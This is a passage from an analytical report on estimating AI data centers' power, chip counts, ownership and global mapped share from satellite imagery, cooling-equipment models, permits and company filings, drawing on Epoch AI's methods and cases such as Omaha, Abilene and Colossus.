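The second case was a dispute over the equipment outside a data center whose location everyone knew. xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, began operating the first Colossus site in Memphis in 2024, powering it partly with gas turbines that had no air permit. It later applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

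Aerial photographs taken on 31 March 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental legal group, showed 35 turbines at xAI's Memphis site, Data Center Dynamics reported. In mid-April the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were in use, according to the blog 512 Pixels. But thermal images taken that month suggested that more were running, with nearly all of the turbines giving off significant heat, according to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that was preparing to sue xAI. Reuters could not independently verify the groups' count when they first took it to the county (Sriram, *Gas guzzler*).

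xAI's position was that its "temporary power generation units" complied with all applicable laws. Officials said an exemption allowed the turbines to run for up to 364 days without a permit, according to Sainz (2025), in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*. The Law Center replied that no such exemption existed for turbines, and that the 364 days were over in any case. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported that the county's view contradicted longstanding policy at the federal Environmental Protection Agency.

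The county granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. A satellite image from the day before showed at least 24 still on the site, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). By 19 October, the number visible had fallen to 12.

The Federation's study describes the 35 turbines as a clear violation of a permit for 15 that xAI had received in 2024. That seems to be a mistake, because when the plane flew over, xAI had applied for a permit for 15 but did not yet have one. Outsiders could count the turbines in the photographs but could not tell from them whether the turbines were legal, which depended on the exemption.

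The turbine count also mattered for estimates of the site's computing capacity. In May 2025 the local utility said it was supplying the site with 150 MW. Anyone who took this as the site's total power would have left out whatever the turbines added.

Opponents have since used similar methods across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a gas plant for its data centers. Floodlight's thermal drone footage showed turbines running there. In June 2026 the NAACP and environmental groups counted at least 57 turbines, including 11 that had arrived since mid-May, according to Kanu and Wittenberg (2026), in *Musk's xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says*.

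### Where imagery stops helping

Both of the Federation's cases started from a known address. According to the study, satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding unknown data centers or tracking what happens once a site is running. Its author is a trained imagery analyst who helped annotate Epoch AI's satellite images, so he or she has no obvious reason to understate what the method can do.

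Finding a site without a lead is hard because the buildings can look like other industrial sites and the equipment varies between companies and countries. Smaller data centers are even harder to find because they may occupy part of an existing commercial building, with none of the usual outward signs of a data center. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

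SemiAnalysis, which advertises that it measures sites "long before" their announcement, starts with property records and permits and adds satellite images when ground is broken. It too usually relies on a written record to find a site. The Federation considers automated detection from images alone mostly conceptual at present.

The outside of a building changes little once it is finished. Cars in the parking lot show that staff are probably there, but little else. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation's study concludes that rough estimates of power are more feasible, but that such images can't show the chips. Images taken during construction, before the roof goes on, give the best indication of what will be inside, because the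 layout of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the builder has planned.

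## How is computing capacity estimated from imagery and permits, and how accurate is it?

Outsiders estimate a data center's computing capacity mainly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the power the computers draw turns into heat, so the size of the cooling plant shows roughly how much power they can draw, which limits how many chips the building can run. Epoch AI, which publishes its formulas, believes that 80% of its estimates of this power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimates of computing capacity are less certain because they also depend on the type of chip, which Epoch usually has to infer.

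### From cooling equipment to power

Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It found that the amount of heat a unit can remove is closely related to features visible from above, such as the number and diameter of its fans and its floor space. An air-cooled chiller has many small fans (24 per unit at Stargate Abilene), and its cooling capacity rises with the number of fans. A cooling tower has a few much larger fans and needs a separate model.

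Two formulas then give the site's power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because power supplies and lights also give off heat that the cooling plant has to remove. Its value lies between 1 and the peak PUE. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* gives a rule of thumb that cooling typically accounts for 60–80% of the electricity that doesn't go to the computers, with electrical losses, lighting and offices accounting for the rest. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4 uses another 40 MW for everything else. By this rule, 8 to 16 MW of that would be losses and lighting, which would put the cooling overhead between 1.08 and 1.16, a range narrow enough that an error in this term has little effect on the capacity estimate.

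The peak PUE matters a little more. Epoch AI's defaults of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else differ by 17%. They come partly from published averages, such as the Uptime Institute's 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW. Epoch AI uses other values when it has better evidence. For example, air-cooled data centers tend to have a higher peak PUE than those with evaporative cooling, because air carries heat away less efficiently.

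### A check against a permit in Omaha

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is one of the few places where outsiders can compare Epoch AI's cooling model with an official document. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, the model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document for the site gives the capacity of the towers as a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts. The conversion takes two steps:

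144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The model's figure is only 0.6% lower than the permit's. But the permit gives a nominal capacity, so the match shows that the model can reproduce a cooling tower's rating from its fans, not how much power the data center's computers use.

In Omaha, the installed cooling capacity seems to far exceed what the IT load needs. With a cooling overhead of about 1.05, reasonable for a site with a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 MW of cooling could serve about 200 MW of IT power. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling, or Epoch AI may have found evidence of a lower load in the regulatory filings it also used. Either way, someone with only the satellite image and the two formulas would have estimated the building's IT power at about two and a half times Epoch AI's figure.

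### From power to chips

The next step is to divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the servers and networking equipment:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

Chip power is the maximum in the manufacturer's data sheet, about 1,200 watts for a GB200. Multiplying this by the server overhead of 1.53 and the IT overhead of 1.14 gives about 2,090 watts per chip. A building with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 47,800 GB200 chips, or about 121,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at 2.53 H100e per chip.

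If the estimate of 100 MW were off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be anywhere from 71 to 140 MW. The building would then hold between 34,000 and 67,000 chips, or 86,000 to 169,000 H100e, with the high end almost twice the low end.

This calculation assumes that the building is full of GB200s, and other chips give very different results. In Omaha, Epoch AI estimates more computing capacity for newer buildings with the same 79 MW of IT power. The first, which opened in April 2024, holds an estimated 40,000 H100e, and the third, which opened around the end of June 2026, holds about 111,000. Epoch AI expects a fifth, due in July 2028, to hold about 401,000. In China, where Huawei uses its own Ascend chips, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives an estimate of 81,000 H100e for a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of IT power.

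The table below scales these cases to 100 MW.

| Chips in the building | H100e at 100 MW | Range if the power is out by a factor of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, Horinger, 2026 | 48,000 | 34,000–67,000 |
| Google chips, Omaha, 2024 | 51,000 | 36,000–71,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 69,000 | 49,000–96,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 121,000 | 86,000–169,000 |
| Google chips, Omaha, 2026 | 141,000 | 100,000–197,000 |
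| Google chips, Omaha, projected for 2028 | 508,000 | 363,000–711,000 |

The choice of chip changes the capacity estimate by a factor of almost three between the operating sites at Horinger and Omaha. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that AI chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold each year. Assuming chips that are a year too old would therefore cause a larger error than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows for power. If both errors were in the same direction, the capacity estimate would be off by a factor of more than two.

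Rules of thumb that ignore chip type go out of date quickly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, treats 10 MW as about 10,000 H100 equivalents, which was a fair middle value between the H100 and the GB200. At the density Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 10 MW would hold about 51,000 H100 equivalents.

The overheads are another source of error, though a smaller one. Epoch AI calculates the server overhead for Nvidia's chips from data sheets. For other companies' servers it uses a combined factor of 1.74 from an Nvidia system, which assumes that Google, Amazon and Huawei servers divide power in much the same way. Sources also disagree somewhat about the same chip's power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, while Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts per chip gives 7.3 MW.

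Misreading either a chip's quoted speed or its name can double or halve the result. Nvidia normally quotes a speed that chips reach only "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications by zero. Epoch AI halves this figure because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs don't use the shortcut. The H100's data sheet, for instance, gives 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the 1,979 trillion in the formula. The name GB200 strictly refers to a module containing two B200 GPUs, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single GPUs. Taking the name literally would give a count of 100,000.

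When a company reveals the type and number of its chips, Epoch AI can instead estimate IT power from them, multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip and by 1.14. It considers this more reliable than counting fans, but the figures are harder to get. When it lacks them, it infers the chips from what the owner probably bought in the quarter before the building opened.

### What permits add

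American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. Epoch AI finds that these permits list at least the number of generators and the capacity of each. Companies often install enough generators to power the whole site at peak load, so multiplying the two numbers gives an estimate of facility power.

If a permit lists 60 generators of 2.5 MW each, together they could supply 150 MW for the computers and cooling combined. Dividing by the peak PUE gives 125 MW of IT power for a hyperscaler and 107 MW for any other operator.

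Estimates of computing capacity based on backup generators can be much too low. Some companies install far less backup capacity than their peak load, and Epoch AI says that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. One likely reason is that a company can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, so a power cut delays the work but doesn't cut off any customers. If so, a company might buy generators only for the part of a site that answers users' requests. An analyst who assumed full backup would then miss most of the training capacity, which is often what outsiders want to know.

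A permit can also overstate what is on the site if the company delays construction. In January 2025, Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so anyone who relied on the original plans would have expected that capacity too early. Satellite images avoid this problem but give a less precise figure for power.

Gas turbines need air permits too, whether they are a site's main supply or its backup. Some applications also contain blueprints, and Google's filings in Omaha include details of the cooling towers. An analyst with such a document doesn't have to estimate cooling capacity from fans.

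### How close the estimates come

The evidence Epoch AI has published since announcing its database in November 2025 suggests that its capacity estimates are good for a method that starts with counting fans, but that their margins of error are not especially narrow. In the announcement, Epoch wrote that it could estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

Epoch AI has found a documented cooling capacity for only two sites, and it calls its estimates for both near-perfect. For some other sites it has a different reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, and the cooling model's predictions fall between 77% and 118% of that value. If that range held for every site, a site that the model put at 100 MW would really have between 85 and 130 MW.

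These accuracy figures probably don't hold everywhere. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest error was higher at first, and that it then tuned the model using the same reference data along with theoretical considerations. The range of 77% to 118% therefore shows how well the model fits the sites Epoch AI used to tune it, and the model would likely be less accurate on other sites. The reference values are themselves partly estimates. They also exist only for sites about which someone has disclosed something, and the most secretive companies may build differently from the rest.

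The product specifications suggest that errors could be much larger. Depending on how a company runs its equipment, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. For example, a chiller removes less heat on a hot day than on a mild one, and an image doesn't show which conditions the designers planned for. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice.

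The factor of 1.4 is therefore the safer figure to use. It allows for more error than the fitted range, though one estimate in five is still off by more than that factor. Epoch AI does not describe it as the result of a test on sites not used in the fit, either. A stronger test would compare estimates Epoch AI had already published with figures companies disclosed later.

### Abilene and Colossus

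When Epoch AI has several sources for a site, it combines them, as it did for Stargate Abilene. It had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports of the site's capacity, and others from the cooling and chip models. The developer, Crusoe, had also published the power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report. Epoch AI compared the six estimates and settled on 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is 105 MW of IT power.

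The highest of the six estimates was 37% above the lowest, even though Abilene is among the best-documented AI data centers. At a site with one permit and a few images, nobody could know whether the single available estimate was near the top or the bottom of such a range. Choosing 147 also took judgement, since the midpoint would have been about 165.

A site's total can be wrong even if the figure for each building is right, because the total also depends on how many buildings are running. In October 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Abilene by 197 MW, close to the IT power of two buildings. This suggests that Epoch had misjudged when two buildings started up rather than how much power they use.

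The first Colossus site in Memphis is a weak test of how accurate these estimates are. Epoch AI estimated its capacity at roughly 200 to 500 MW, which the Federation of American Scientists considers consistent with the published figure of 300 MW. But that range is so wide that almost any plausible figure would have fallen within it. The 300 MW also covers only the supply that xAI requested from the local utility and excludes the gas turbines.

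The estimate from substations in Memphis was closer. In July 2024 the utility published a satellite image on which it had marked an existing substation of 8 MW and a planned one of 150 MW. Later images showed a third substation of about the same size as the planned one. The Federation's study inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, for a total of 308 MW. The utility's figures came to 300 MW, with 8 from the existing substation, 142 from the second and 150 from the third. The study could estimate the third substation's capacity because the utility had labelled a similar one next door.

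A rough estimate can contradict a claim that is far enough off. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, with a reported 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's satellite image showed only 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. With a cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support about 320 MW of IT power and 450 MW of facility power. Even if the equipment could remove twice as much heat as the model predicted, facility power would have been only about 900 MW. At 2,090 watts each, 550,000 chips would have needed about 1,150 MW for the computing equipment alone. Unless Epoch AI had missed a large part of the cooling plant, the site could not have run that many chips at full power when the satellite passed over.

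### When the cooling misleads

Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5 GW. Both have fans on top, but the condensers don't evaporate water. Evaporation absorbs a great deal of heat, so a tower can remove much more heat than a dry unit with similar fans. The mistake therefore made the estimate too high.

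Epoch AI noticed the problem because 1.5 GW, about two thirds of the IT power Microsoft plans for the entire site, was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that only doubled the estimate for an ordinary building would have been much harder to notice. Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to correctly identify the type of each group of cooling units.

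Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans to count, so Epoch AI has to estimate their power from other evidence. This is a serious gap because Amazon's New Carlisle campus is the second-largest known AI data center. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack, but the model will still not cover the buildings that already exist.

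A correct estimate of a building's cooling capacity can still overstate the number of chips inside if the building is partly empty. To account for this at Horinger, Epoch AI multiplied the buildings' chip capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding data center district. Without this adjustment, its chip estimate would have been almost a third higher. The adjustment assumes that Huawei's buildings are as full as the district average.

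### Can images measure computing at all?

About a year before Epoch AI announced its database, Heim and Pilz objected that satellite images reveal little about a site's chips or power consumption. The Federation replied in its study that images can still confirm visible infrastructure and support broad estimates of capacity.

On power capacity, the evidence published since then mostly supports the reply. An estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 is good enough to tell a 100 MW building from a 300 MW one and to rank most large sites, but not those of similar size. For example, Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta, the third- to fifth-largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking, could be in a different order if the estimates were based on cooling alone.

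Heim and Pilz were right about consumption, which is different from capacity. According to the Federation's study, an analyst can count cooling towers but can't determine how fast their fans are turning, though images can sometimes show that they are turning. At Horinger, Epoch AI treated coloured motion artefacts on the fans, and water vapour above the towers, as signs that a building was operating. In March 2026 it saw vapour above one building but none above another, which had all its towers but still had a crane over it, so it did not yet count the second as operational at full capacity. These signs can distinguish a running building from an idle one, but they give little indication of whether it is running at 40% or 90% of its capacity.

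The objection is strongest for the chips. Epoch AI's method does not determine their type or number from satellite images, so its published figures for H100 equivalents (H100e) are only partly based on measurements of the building. The figures also depend on information about the company, which is only as reliable as the identification of the chips' owner.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it unlikely that satellites could distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one. Epoch AI tries to do this at Horinger, where work on three zones of the campus began at the same time. It concluded that the west and south zones have enough cooling for AI and that the north zone does not. Cooling is a sensible clue because AI racks are much more power-dense than others. But the inference relies on cooling alone, and a building full of other power-hungry computers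 could look the same from above.

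## Who owns and who uses the chips in a building that has been found?

Outsiders can usually work out which company owns the chips in a large AI data center. They often have to guess which AI developer uses them, and they seldom know how much of the site each user has. AI developers mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, under contracts that are often secret. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a building can therefore fail to show who uses the chips and how much each user has.

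### From landlord to AI developer

Land records and building permits lead most directly to the landlord or developer, who may not own the chips. In a leased data center, the landlord typically provides the building and its basic systems, and the tenant brings the computers. The property firm JLL forecast that such a building would cost an average of $11.3 million per megawatt in 2026 without computers, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)*. Epoch AI estimates that a complete AI data center costs $38 million per megawatt of IT power, including $26 million for servers and networking. The landlord may therefore own less than a third of the site by value.

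The tenant isn't necessarily the user either. A cloud company may fill the building with chips and rent them to an AI developer, and sometimes there is another company between them. Microsoft gets some of its computing from "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Meta owns a huge number of chips but also rents some from Google and the neocloud CoreWeave.

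Stargate Abilene has one of the best-documented chains, with OpenAI's models running on Oracle's chips in Crusoe's buildings on Lancium's land. The chain at Colossus 1 in Memphis is shorter, and even the user's share is public, since Anthropic rents the entire site from SpaceXAI. SpaceX disclosed the price before its IPO. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, under a contract that runs to May 2029. But *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 at the earliest, so the user could change within a few months without any visible change to the building.

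The user of Google's Omaha data center is less certain. Google owns the chips, and Epoch AI lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", Google's own AI lab. The label doesn't show how likely this guess is to be right. The only document Epoch AI cites for the site is a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers, which isn't evidence of whose models run there. Google divides its chips among DeepMind, products such as search and advertising, and cloud customers. One of those customers is Anthropic, so the Omaha site could be running a competitor's models.

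Sometimes outsiders know who uses the chips but not where they are, and the owner is a little-known company. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose bought Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic, so Google does not own every TPU. The company has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which pieced this together from four other companies' filings. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes what appears to be the same deal and gives the chips' locations only as "reportedly" New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

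### How trackers trace chip sales to owners

Trackers can also identify owners without looking at buildings, by dividing the chips sold among their buyers. This is fairly simple for chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Epoch AI assigns Trainium chips to Amazon and TPUs to Google, though it plans to revisit this as Broadcom starts selling TPUs to outside customers. It assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group.

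Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute and are harder to trace, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells through server manufacturers. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers combined. In the quarter ending January 2026, the top five accounted for slightly over 50%. Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates to divide this share among individual companies. For example, Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue.

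Epoch AI then checks these shares against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. Analysts' figures for 2024 implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending, which seemed implausible during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible but relies partly on judgement. Because the shares have to fit within Nvidia's total, overestimating one company's share also means underestimating others'.

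For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI estimates chip ownership from the capacity of the company's known data centers, so agreement between the ownership figures and the site figures is not independent evidence that either is right.

According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI's data trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to named companies. The paper assigns 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to other owners. It calls these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e), because Epoch AI's total for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e. The number of physical chips would be different.

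Measured in H100 equivalents, about 78% of the total has a named owner, 6% belongs to Chinese companies as a group and 17% falls under "Other". Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These figures don't include chips sold after 2025.

The 17% includes some smaller owners that Epoch AI can identify, such as Tesla, but groups under "Other" to keep its charts simple. It probably also includes many smuggled chips, since somebody bought them before smuggling them and the figure for China leaves them out.

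A named owner is also less informative than it sounds. Epoch AI assigns chips to the company it thinks controls them, even if outside investors partly own them, as they will at Meta's Hyperion site. Its ownership data don't show where the chips are, and they include most chips as soon as the manufacturer records the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

### What company filings add

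Securities filings are good evidence of who supplies an AI developer, because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. It disclosed $895.4 billion in future computing commitments in an amendment on 2 November (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). A second amendment eight days later raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with some obligations lasting until 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

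The filing also gives an idea of how much Anthropic depends on each supplier. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Deals with SpaceX could add as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

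The location and amount of the planned computing are much harder to work out from these sums. Commentators have broken the commitments down by supplier, date and amount, but it is unclear from their accounts whether the 318-page filing also gives addresses or megawatts. The dollar total is a poor substitute for megawatts because it combines chips, buildings and power under contracts of very different lengths. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of it either depends on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or can be cancelled.

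The filing contains some clues for a search. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first dedicated data center opened in 2026 and that Fluidstack provides development and operations services. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power plants, which are visible in satellite images. Anthropic had earlier announced that it was building with Fluidstack in Texas and New York, which narrows the search to two large states.

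A supplier's filing can be more useful than the developer's own. Cape Fear Advisors found that TeraWulf had disclosed a lease of about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus, apparently the one in Hancock County, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. The campus has a 482 MW power connection, which is 1.2 times as large, so 401 MW is probably the power for the IT equipment and 482 MW the power for the whole facility. In this case, an outsider can learn the site, the user and the capacity before the data center opens.

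Some suppliers disclose less to regulators. Cape Fear Advisors found CoreWeave's deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a CoreWeave press release but not in any of CoreWeave's securities filings.

### Why the owner's home country matters

A government can inspect a data center on its own territory, but another government may have power over the company that runs it. Under the nationality principle in international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over its own companies even when they act abroad. The US and China both have laws that require their companies to comply with requests for data wherever the data is stored. If an American cloud company ran a data center in India, India could inspect the building, and the US could try to make the company keep records on its customers or enforce rules on how they use the chips.

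In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected data on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the US. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment, which the researchers use as a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of total investment, probably an underestimate because information about China is scarce.

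Secrecy affects these results too, because projects with no identified operator made up 36% of the investment. The American share could be from 48% to 84%, depending on who runs those projects.

The sample may also be skewed, because the researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects" or partnerships with large companies to build them. That search probably favoured deals that governments like to publicise. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, so the study misses two years of rapid construction.

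The study still makes a convincing case that a map of data centers by country is a poor guide to which governments have power over them. But legal jurisdiction doesn't guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that control also depends on whether the company cooperates, what a government can enforce and which international agreements apply. The user may come from a third country. Chinese companies, for example, can rent computing abroad, which a US licensing rule has addressed since November 2026.

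### What nobody can calculate without user data

The most important missing figure is how much computing capacity each AI developer has. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total power capacity over time. For the others, Epoch AI has to estimate capacity from spending, analysts' estimates and known data centers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the resulting estimates for December 2025.

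| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could be ahead. The high estimate for DeepMind is two and a half times the low one, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Even OpenAI's range is wide, because the company disclosed its power capacity but not its chips. Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that the models behind these estimates involve some guesswork.

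SpaceXAI's range is by far the narrowest because its data centers are well documented and, in 2025, it had not yet begun renting capacity to Anthropic. Now that it rents capacity out, a good estimate of the computing power at its sites is no longer enough to show how much it has for its own models.

Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user of one of the two largest known data centers, New Carlisle (818,000 H100e), and as one of three users of the other, Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100e). Even if both capacity figures were exactly right and Anthropic did use all of New Carlisle, its capacity at the two sites could be anywhere from just over 818,000 to almost 2.3 million H100e, depending on its share of Colossus 2. The terms of the rental contract might narrow that range, but better satellite images would not.

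## How much of the world's AI compute can outsiders place on a map?

Outsiders can place roughly half of the world's AI compute at identified sites. Epoch AI put the share at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the identified sites are large, recent campuses in the United States. The evidence for China is much thinner. Trackers have documented only a few large sites there, and one estimate of the compute available to Chinese companies ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

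### From sites and sales to a percentage

Coverage is a fraction:

Coverage = H100e at identified sites ÷ H100e of all deployed AI chips

Epoch AI gets the first number by adding up the sites in its database. Nobody can count the second directly, so Epoch AI estimates it from chip sales. The sales figures are also estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, they are based on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, and cover five vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

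When the database opened in November 2025, its 13 sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents that customers had received. Epoch AI put this share at about 15% (both counts are rounded).

| Date | Sites in the database | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2025 | 13 | about 15% |
| July 2026 | more than 60 | 27% |
| 16 September 2026 | 86 | 44% |
| 3 December 2026 | 99 (end of November) | 46% |

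Liang reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) that the sites represented about 12 million H100e in July, including sites still under construction. Dividing that figure by 27% would therefore give a misleading world total of 44 million, more than twice what companies had bought by the end of 2025.

Coverage tripled in 13 months even though the world total was growing quickly. Part of the increase came from construction at sites Epoch AI already knew about, but most of the jump in the summer of 2026 probably came from Epoch AI's research. Construction alone could have raised coverage from 27% to 44% only if the known sites had nearly doubled their computing capacity in about two months. Epoch AI was also adding sites and expanding its research outside the US at the time, so the increase is only weak evidence that companies have become more open.

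Epoch AI has added 13 sites since September, but coverage has risen by only two percentage points. If the world's AI compute doubles about every nine months, it grew by about a fifth in that time, so Epoch AI had to find a fifth more compute just to keep coverage at 44%.

### Why the range is so wide

The top of Epoch AI's interval is more than two and a half times the bottom. Random errors at individual sites can't explain a range that wide. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4. If the errors at 99 sites were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the combined power figure would probably be within about 10% of the truth.

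Errors that skew every site's estimate in the same direction don't cancel out in the total. Epoch AI seldom knows which chips are in a building, so it generally assumes that owners install chips one quarter after buying them. If the usual delay is two quarters, nearly every building holds older chips than Epoch AI thinks. AI chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so the total would be about 12% too high.

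The sales estimates could also be wrong, and an error in them can distort both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* divides the estimated sales among companies, and Epoch AI uses that breakdown to infer which chips each company's buildings contain.

A list of sites covers a smaller share of the compute sold than of the compute installed, because companies have bought some chips that they haven't installed yet. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that sales grow 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the latest quarter always accounts for about a fifth of all the compute ever sold. If none of those chips are installed yet, a list that covers 46% of installed compute covers only about 37% of the compute sold.

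A rough calculation gives a coverage figure similar to Epoch AI's. If the total of 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 also grew 2.5-fold a year, it reached about 47 million by early December 2026, of which perhaps 37 million were installed. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. At that density, all 99 would hold about 17 million H100e, or 46% of the installed total. The match is partly luck, because many of the smaller sites probably have less efficient chips, which would lower the result, and slower growth in the world total would raise it.

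Given this interval, the unmapped share of the world's AI compute could be anywhere from a fifth to more than two thirds. Overestimating chip sales would also make the unmapped share look large, so a large share isn't good evidence of large unknown sites.

### What is missing from the map

Some of the missing compute is in data centers below 100 MW, which attract less news coverage and which Epoch AI gives lower priority than larger ones. If 20 million H100e were missing, as the rough arithmetic implies, and all of them were in 50 MW sites with modern chips, there would be about 400 sites. That is a lot to find and measure individually, but not an implausible number worldwide. Epoch AI's older database of GPU clusters, which relies mainly on company disclosures and news reports, already lists more than 500 clusters and supercomputers, including some that its satellite research also covers.

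Epoch AI's map also mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so it can miss one that a cloud company has since refitted with AI chips. A refit leaves fewer traces than a new campus because it doesn't require clearing land or putting up a steel frame. The owner may need more cooling equipment, but a tracker would notice it only if they were already watching the building.

In places where no permits are online, Epoch AI can still measure what has already been built, but it has much less evidence about what a company will build next.

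The missing sites are therefore likely to be smaller, older and more often outside the US than the sites on the map. Coverage is probably well above 46% for the very largest training sites and lower for the scattered buildings that serve users.

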